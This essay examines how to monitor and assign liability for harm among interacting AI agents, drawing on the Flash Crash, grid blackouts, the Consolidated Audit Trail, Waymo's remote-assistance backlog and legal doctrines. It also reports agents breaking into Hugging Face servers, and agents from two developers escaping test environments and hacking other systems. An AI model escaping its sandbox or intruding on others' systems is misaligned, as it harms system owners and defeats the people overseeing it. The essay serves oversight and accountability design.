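In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing the market before agents fill it. They describe "sandbox economies" in which agents trade with one another, and ask how permeable the boundary with the human economy should be. They expect that, without deliberate planning, agents will end up in a vast market with few barriers separating it from the human economy.

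Their proposals include auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same budget, so that richer users cannot simply outbid the rest. They also propose digital credentials that let an agent prove its identity and record, and automated monitors that would respond first to suspicious behaviour and pass difficult cases to people. A second paper from the same year, *Distributional AGI Safety*, adds circuit breakers for markets of agents.

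The boundary is the hardest part of the proposal to get right. If agents trade only in credits that nobody can exchange for money, a crash does little harm, but a factory's purchasing agent can't use those credits to buy real valves. A daily cap on the money crossing the boundary would be a compromise. It would slow the spread of a crash, as a velocity limit slows a faulty repair system. But a cap on withdrawals also gives every agent a reason to withdraw before the others, just as the threat of a market closure gave shareholders in China a reason to sell first in 2016.

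## Monitoring: what was seen, how fast and by whom

Monitoring can warn people before a cascade starts, alert them while it is under way, or help them work out afterwards what happened. A system that does one of these jobs well may be no help with the others.

| Case | Warning before | Detection during | Reconstruction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No official alarm | An automatic pause in futures after the steepest fall | First findings in 12 days, main account in almost five months |
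| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Oscillations half an hour earlier | About 90 seconds in which to act | Facts in five months, conclusions in nearly 11 |
| Amazon outage, 2025 | None reported | 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS | Three days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | OpenAI staff saw agents leaving messages in late May | Days at Hugging Face, at least a week at OpenAI | A first account two days after OpenAI's alarm, later revised |

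According to AWS, its engineers had traced the failure to DNS by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the database's address disappeared. A less obvious fault began causing connection errors on the load balancers at 5:30 a.m., but Amazon's monitoring did not detect it until 6:52, and engineers needed almost three more hours to fix it.

At 12:38 Amazon knew only what had broken, so it would be unfair to compare those 50 minutes with the five months that American regulators spent on the Flash Crash. The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). Those findings drew on data for over 19 billion traded shares and on price quotes for 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, but Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called them "not very illuminating".

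### Records that do not fit together

Amazon had all the records it needed, but the regulators had to combine records from many firms. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes how difficult this was. The only system that named brokers' customers gave the date of each trade but not the time, and left out unfilled orders. The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Exchanges and other market bodies kept more detailed records, but these were in various formats and generally identified the broker, not the customer.

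Suppose a broker's records show that a fund sold 10,000 shares on 6 May, while an exchange's records show 40 sales by that broker between 2:40 and 2:50 p.m. The records don't show which of the 40 sales were the fund's, or whether the fund sold before the price fell or because it fell. Requests for data could take days or weeks to answer. SEC staff never managed to accurately reconstruct the stock exchanges' order books for that afternoon.

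The European panel on the Iberian blackout also had trouble getting data. ENTSO-E lists letters asking the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica for data. After 16 meetings, the panel still lacked data from some plants.

Clocks in different places also need to agree, or an effect can seem to come before its cause. In the Flash Crash, orders in New Jersey followed prices in Chicago within about eight milliseconds. If the New Jersey clock had been 20 milliseconds behind Chicago's, the records would have shown the reaction about 12 milliseconds before the price change that caused it.

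### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record that follows every order in American shares and options from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

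The system has also cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. This was partly because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reported that the SEC approved further savings in March 2026, including keeping data for a shorter time. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

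The other objection has been about privacy. Investigators want to know who placed an order, but a database that holds this for every investor is an attractive target for thieves. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth. To identify an account holder, regulators have to go back to older systems like the one that slowed them down in 2010.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail and paying for it with money from Congress, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations now run the system together and that comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027. The advocacy group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure the money before taking control, according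 to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

A single owner should make the system easier to run, but the audit trail would still give an incomplete picture of another crash like that of 6 May. It doesn't cover futures, where the Flash Crash began. The proposal would also let most firms' clocks be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so two compliant clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds, more than 12 times the delay between Chicago and New Jersey. And because the SEC dropped its original demand for real-time reporting, the audit trail can be used to reconstruct a crash but not to warn of one.

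A more modest system, MIDAS, was ready much sooner. The SEC has used it since 2013 to collect data that exchanges already sell to traders. Markets Media's *SEC Has Midas Touch* reports that SEC analysts use it to reconstruct "mini flash crashes", in which a share price drops 3 or 5% within seconds and then recovers. MIDAS can show what happened to prices and orders, but it does not identify the traders.

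### Grid sensors with a common clock

After the 2003 blackout in North America, the joint task force had to put thousands of records in order by hand because many recorders were not synchronised to a common time. It recommended recorders with synchronised clocks. Power companies have since installed well over a thousand phasor measurement units, sensors that set their clocks by GPS satellites. These typically measure the grid at least 30 times a second, while older equipment measures it once every few seconds.

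The voltage at every point on a grid rises and falls in a regular cycle, and the points are slightly out of step with one another. These sensors also measure that gap, which a single site cannot do alone. Engineers express the gap as an angle, and it widens when the lines between two places carry more power or when one of the lines is lost. At 60 cycles a second, one millisecond is 0.06 of a cycle, or about 22 degrees. A clock error of that size could easily hide a dangerous strain or make a healthy grid look strained.

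The sensors seem a clearer success than the audit trail, perhaps because they record voltages rather than people, and because operators can use them before anything fails. But seeing a problem isn't enough if, as in Spain, the voltage rises faster than staff can respond by hand.

### Did trading data give a warning?

Several researchers have argued that the Flash Crash was visible in advance. Stephen Elston of the firm Quantia Analytics said that real-time monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning of the worst of the crash in some shares, according to WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?*. A minute is enough time for an automatic safeguard to act, but not for a committee to decide what to do. However, a warning signal is much easier to find once you know when the crash happened.

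#### VPIN

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara claimed in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that their measure, VPIN, had detected a growing danger hours and even days before the crash. VPIN, or "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", is based on the idea that market makers lose money when better-informed traders are all on one side of the market, and withdraw if this goes on too long.

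To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into blocks of equal volume, typically 50 per average day. The imbalance of each block is

|contracts bought − contracts sold| ÷ contracts in the block

where "bought" means that the buyer accepted a standing offer. A block with 700 purchases and 300 sales has an imbalance of 0.4. VPIN is the average over the last 50 blocks.

The dispute is largely about how to count purchases. Easley and colleagues estimated them from price changes. They counted most of a minute's volume as purchases if the price rose sharply during that minute, and as sales if it fell sharply. A volatile market can therefore produce a high VPIN even when purchases and sales are balanced.

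In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that the measure reached its record high after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it rose mechanically with trading volume. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity* (2015), they used records that identified purchases almost perfectly. With these accurate counts, VPIN moved in the opposite direction. Easley and colleagues rejected the 2014 criticism in a published rejoinder.

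*A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (2013), by Wu, Bethel, Gu and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was more favourable to VPIN. The team tried 16,000 ways of calculating it on about 100 futures contracts. With well-chosen settings, volatility was above average after 93% of very high readings. But above-average volatility is much more common than a crash. With 50 blocks a day and an alarm for the top 1% of readings, a single contract would produce about 126 alarms a year. Many would come in clusters, and almost none would precede anything like the crash of 6 May 2010.

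Andersen and Bondarenko make the stronger argument. VPIN may help a trader judge how volatile the next hour will be, but it is not a sound basis for an exchange to halt trading.

#### How much trading sets off more trading

Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette tried to measure gain directly in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012). They used a Hawkes process, a model in which events arrive at some background rate and each event temporarily makes further ones more likely. The gain, n, is the average number of further price changes that each change directly triggers. It is also the share of all price changes caused by earlier ones. When n is 0.7, each outside event leads to about 3.3 changes, of which 2.3, or 70%, are reactions.

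For the E-mini, their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to over 0.7 from 2007. It also rose during the Flash Crash, but not on 27 April 2010, when prices fell after a downgrade of Greek government debt. That suggests a way to tell a cascade from a reaction to news while it is happening, but not a way to predict one.

Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013). They allowed the effect of each price change to fade much more slowly, and found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. If they are right, markets have always been near the point where activity sustains itself, and automation has only made the reactions faster. That would also make n useless as a warning, because it would always be close to its maximum.

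Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model* (2015) that such a result can be an illusion. Suppose a market has ten price changes a minute in the morning and 100 a minute in the afternoon because of a news announcement, and none of them causes another. A model that assumes a constant background rate can only account for the bunching in the afternoon by treating some changes as the cause of others.

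The estimate thus depends heavily on assumptions about how long reactions last and how steady the background is. It could help compare one day with another in the same market, but nobody has shown that it measures how close the market is to a crash.

### When the people watching are overloaded

Human oversight can fail when many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic.

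Waymo explained the stoppages three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 600 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes, which makes 60 requests a minute, and that staff can answer 40 a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 200 cars are stuck and 400 are moving. Each stuck car then waits five minutes for an answer. In a real city, the stuck cars would also block the others.

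Waymo's explanation is plausible and fits what people saw on the streets. But the company did not say how many requests the cars made, how many staff were available or how long the cars waited. The 7,000 successful crossings mean little without the number of failures. Poor mobile coverage during the power cut could also have delayed answers, and Waymo's account does not rule this out.

The case passes the isolation test, because a single car at a dark light would have got its answer quickly. The confirmation rule was a sensible precaution when Waymo had few cars. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation. This reduces the queue by relying less on human judgement, which is safe only if the cars' software makes good enough decisions.

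Companies that require human approval for their AI agents' riskier actions could face the same problem. If 1,000 agents request approval at once and each request takes 30 seconds to read, one person needs more than eight hours to answer them all. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few reviewers during the kind of event that approval is meant to guard against.

### Watching a population of agents

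Suppose 1,000 agents use the same service. Each sends ten requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of about three. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation of their 10,000 total requests a minute is only about 95, because the ups and downs mostly cancel out.

Now suppose that the correlation between any two agents is 0.1. This is so weak that one agent's rate explains only 1% of the variation in another's. The total now varies by

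3 × √(1,000 × (1 + 999 × 0.1)) ≈ 950

or ten times as much. Each agent's own log could look the same in both cases, so no amount of care in reading the logs one at a time would reveal the difference. The service's operator could find it just by recording the total, without reading anyone's messages.

Operators could also measure how alike the agents' actions are, for example by calculating how often two agents chosen at random do the same thing in the same minute. If 1,000 agents are spread evenly over 20 possible actions, this happens about 5% of the time. If 600 of them choose one action and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19, it happens about 37% of the time.

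A record of message flow would show which agents exchange messages and how quickly new agents join. The quick early growth of OpenAI's improvised message board should have stood out on a service not meant for conversation, even if nobody had read the posts.

Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms watch for patterns such as synchronised price moves and mass switching between suppliers. They would require every seller to share its monitoring data with the platform, because sellers profit from collusion. In their example, the platform automatically suspends agents that raise prices together. That seems too hasty, and somebody should investigate an alarm before it leads to a penalty, since competing sellers also raise their prices together when their costs go up. Similar behaviour can come from agents influencing one another or from a shared outside cause, and the two are hard to tell apart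 even with excellent data, as the dispute over the Hawkes process shows.

#### Identifiers and incident reports

To investigate an incident involving several companies, someone has to connect their records. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had broken into its servers.

Reid and colleagues propose giving agents on a shared platform identities that anyone can trace to a responsible organisation. Each organisation would sign the records of what its agents did, and a shared log would make later changes to those records visible. Signing a record would commit the organisation to one version of events, though it wouldn't prove that version true.

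Technical standards for such identities exist on the open internet, but as of August 2026 no widely trusted body issued the identities themselves. Reid and colleagues compare this with proving a website's identity, which became much easier once the service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. An identity is also hard to cancel once others rely on it. The audit trail took 14 years even though the SEC had legal power over every exchange and broker involved, and nobody has such power over all AI agents.

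Shared incident reporting is also at an early stage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that gathers news reports about AI. One entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, classifies research on interacting agents as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because the articles described tests and possible harms. The distinction is reasonable, but AI wrote both the summary and the classification, so the entry is weak evidence about the danger. A monitor based on the news will also miss harms that nobody reports, such as prices that stay a few percent too high.

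California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, when this causes death or injury. A buying panic among agents that all worked as intended would probably not count, and there may be no single developer with enough of the records to recognise it.

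## Who answers for the harm

In an invented case, a grower leaves $30,000 of cut flowers in a rented cold room overnight for a truck to collect. Three firms' AI agents are involved, and they deal with one another through a booking platform.

The warehouse's agent cancels a collection if the truck will be more than ten minutes late. The trucking firm's agent then books the next half-hourly slot and gives the truck a short job to fill the time, which makes it 15 minutes late again. To save electricity, a cooling contractor's agent switches off the cooling half an hour before each collection, since the doors will soon be open. One night the truck misses 16 slots in a row, the cooling stays off for eight hours, and the flowers awaiting collection wilt.

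This harm passes both the isolation test and the replacement test, because no agent alone would have ruined the flowers and any late truck could have started the loop. But suppose the contractor had already received two complaints about warm rooms and still hadn't limited how long the cooling could stay off.

All three firms then caused the loss, in the sense that a different rule at any one of them would have saved the flowers. Only the contractor was clearly at fault. The booking platform may be best placed to prevent a repeat, because it sees all three agents' messages and could alert a person after the third cancellation. People use "responsible" to mean causing a loss, being at fault for it, or being best placed to prevent another, which causes a lot of confusion. Someone can also be at fault without causing the harm. For example, Sarao spoofed the market on the day of the Flash Crash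 but probably did not cause it.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson proposed asking whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Thompson rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone collectively.

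Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies this to organisations more generally and rejects several common excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which sounds much like the replacement test. If it excused one person, it would excuse every possible substitute too, and nobody would be responsible. Suppose two factories each dump enough waste to poison a river. Both caused the poisoning, even though stopping just one of them would not have prevented it. We can therefore use the replacement test to help explain a disaster, but not to excuse anyone involved.

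Ignorance is also a poor excuse if mistakes of that kind were likely. The contractor knew that its rooms sometimes got too warm, and that was reason enough to act, even without foreseeing 16 missed slots.

The harm can be far greater than anyone's share of the blame, as when a wrongly set relay contributes to a national blackout. Thompson therefore proposes making particular people responsible in advance for an organisation's design. They would look for dangerous arrangements and change them or recommend changes, and could be blamed if they didn't.

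These overseers need to be knowledgeable and independent, but the people who know the most are usually insiders. The booking platform knows more about the loop than anyone, but it is hardly independent if it earns a fee on every booking.

Appointing an overseer is the best response to the problem of many hands, because it gives somebody a reason to act before the harm occurs. But someone must have the authority to appoint the overseer, and three unrelated firms would need a contract or a law to establish that authority.

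### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, which arises when machines keep learning after they are sold. Normally the operator is responsible for harm from a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for harm from one that does not. A machine that keeps learning fits neither case well, because nobody can predict exactly what it will do.

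One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for something it could not have predicted or prevented. He also doubts that society will give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

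In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reply that there is no such gap. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases the blame is indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still to blame for getting into it. Similarly, engineers, manufacturers or regulators may be to blame for releasing a machine without proper safeguards. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

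Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. This seems too quick, since the argument depends largely on how they define "fitting". Their point about indirect blame is much stronger, and it applies well to language-model agents. Nobody can predict exactly what a group of agents will do, but developers know by now that groups can behave badly, so a company that gives them broad access without supervision can't claim it didn't know.

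Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a "control gap", which exists when an agent has less control over its behaviour than it morally should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. There is a duty to close such gaps, for example through human control or safety engineering, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. However, the definition applies to one agent at a time. The warehouse's and trucking firm's agents posed little risk separately, so the definition does not settle who should have checked how they worked together.

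### One root cause or several

Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that naming a root cause of an accident is "fundamentally wrong", because well-defended systems fail only when several small faults combine, each necessary but not sufficient. After the accident, hindsight makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Fixing the last step before the accident does little good, because the same combination is unlikely to recur, and the fix often makes the system more complicated.

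The engineer Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, makes a related argument in a 2019 handbook on accident analysis. Investigators using her method ask which controls should have prevented the accident, and why the people involved thought their decisions were sensible at the time. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* is a short version of the handbook.

In the flower case, an investigator looking for a root cause would find the two complaints and stop there. The contractor would limit how long the cooling could stay off, which would keep the next load cold, but the truck would still miss its slots and reach the market late.

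The opposite danger is that people use "no single culprit" to excuse negligence. Thompson discusses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The choice may have been politically sensible, but Thompson argues that an analysis that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for future decision makers. If an inquiry into the flowers blamed only "the interaction", other contractors would learn that they can safely ignore complaints.

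The two views conflict less than they seem to. Cook is right that the contractor's carelessness could not have ruined the flowers on its own, but that does not excuse it. Investigators should work out how the loop operated, then ask whether each firm took reasonable care. Several may have failed to, which is why Spain's regulator could open cases against both the grid operator and power companies. In aviation, accident investigators look for causes and courts decide on blame.

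### What a victim would have to prove

The grower's easiest claim is probably under its contract with the warehouse. If the warehouse promised cold storage, the grower only has to show that the room got warm, and the warehouse can try to recover what it pays from the other companies. But many victims have no contract with any of the companies involved. They would have to rely on one of four other approaches, some of which would need new law.

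| Approach | What the victim must prove | Problem when several companies hold the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A firm was careless, and this contributed to the loss | Proof of carelessness is in the firm's own files, and proof of its effect may be in other firms' logs |
| Strict liability | A defective product or a specified activity caused the loss | The victim must still trace the loss to a particular agent |
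| Shared liability | The defendants belong to the group behind the loss, and the usual grounds for liability exist | The defendants can be made to sort out who did what |
| Duty on the venue | The platform broke a specific duty, and keeping it would have prevented the loss | Most of the records are in one place, if the platform had to keep them |

#### Fault

A claim based on fault is well suited for use against the contractor, which ignored two complaints. The same claim would probably fail against the trucking firm, which could say it had no way of knowing about the cooling rule. American courts let claimants demand a good deal of the other side's evidence before trial, but many European courts allow much less.

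Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to trace a harm to one agent. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better record-keeping helps with the first two problems but not the last. Even if investigators find the right agent, they may not be able to link it to a responsible person or company, for example because several users share one account.

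#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to that product, as they should when agents interact.

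The directive would not help the grower, because it covers personal injury and private property but not goods used only for business. A defect is also hard to prove if every agent did what its owner wanted. A stricter law could help victims by making companies pay for any harm their agents contribute to. But a firm that could not have known about the other agents' rules could do little except buy insurance or use fewer agents. Insurance may be a reasonable answer for true accidents, and Matthias mentions it as one way society already spreads their cost.

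#### Shared liability

The best-known precedent for sharing liability is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its market share unless it could prove it had not made those pills.

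Dividing damages by market share makes sense when there are many victims. If a company with 10% of the market pays 10% of each of 1,000 equal claims, it pays the equivalent of 100 full claims. Its own pills would have caused about 100 of the injuries if all the pills were equally dangerous.

This is a weaker precedent for AI agents than it first appears. In *Sindell*, nobody knew whose pills had caused the injury, whereas the grower might know exactly what each agent did and that all three contributed. *Sindell* also made it easier to prove who caused the harm, but not that the drug was defective or that its makers had been careless.

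Market share can also be a poor measure of contribution. In the earlier example of a panic over valves, factories using Model A responded eight times as strongly as the others. If they made up half the market, they would place 89% of the extra orders. A court could divide the cost according to how strongly each agent reacted, but it would need detailed logs.

When courts cannot divide a harm among the firms liable for it, they can apply joint and several liability. The victim can collect the full amount from any one of those firms, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. This helps victims, but a firm that was only slightly careless may have to pay the full amount if the others have no money.

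#### Duties on the venue

A law could require the booking platform to keep a joint record, watch for repeated cancellations and pause bookings when necessary. The grower would then only have to prove that the platform had neglected one of these duties and that the flowers would otherwise have survived. This seems the most promising approach where agents share a venue, because it gives the platform a reason to prevent the harm as well as a duty to pay for it.

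Making platform operators liable for failing to stop harmful activity might make them too eager to stop harmless activity. On the other hand, Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted activity across several platforms and the halt caused damage. Any duty to halt should therefore protect operators who make reasonable mistakes. Operator liability would not help when agents meet on the open internet, where there is no platform operator to sue.

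### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

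These duties are a poor fit for harm that arises between agents. They fall on the model's developer, which may see little of what happens when its customers' agents interact with agents running on other models. Fines also don't compensate victims. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a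 test counts as real-world testing when the agents escape by accident.

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act on each risk, and where nobody is. They leave legal blame aside.

Reid and colleagues advise a company that runs all the agents to decide in advance who is accountable for each part of the system. Where companies share a platform, the platform or a joint agreement can allocate liability and settle disputes. In one of their examples, a buyer lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. In practice, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

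Some jobs are left undone. For example, nobody collects reports of the less dramatic failures that companies find in their own agents and mostly don't disclose.

Asking who can act is a practical way to find the people Thompson would hold responsible for a system's design. But someone who can act isn't always obliged to. The booking platform could have saved the flowers, though it didn't have to unless a contract or law required it.
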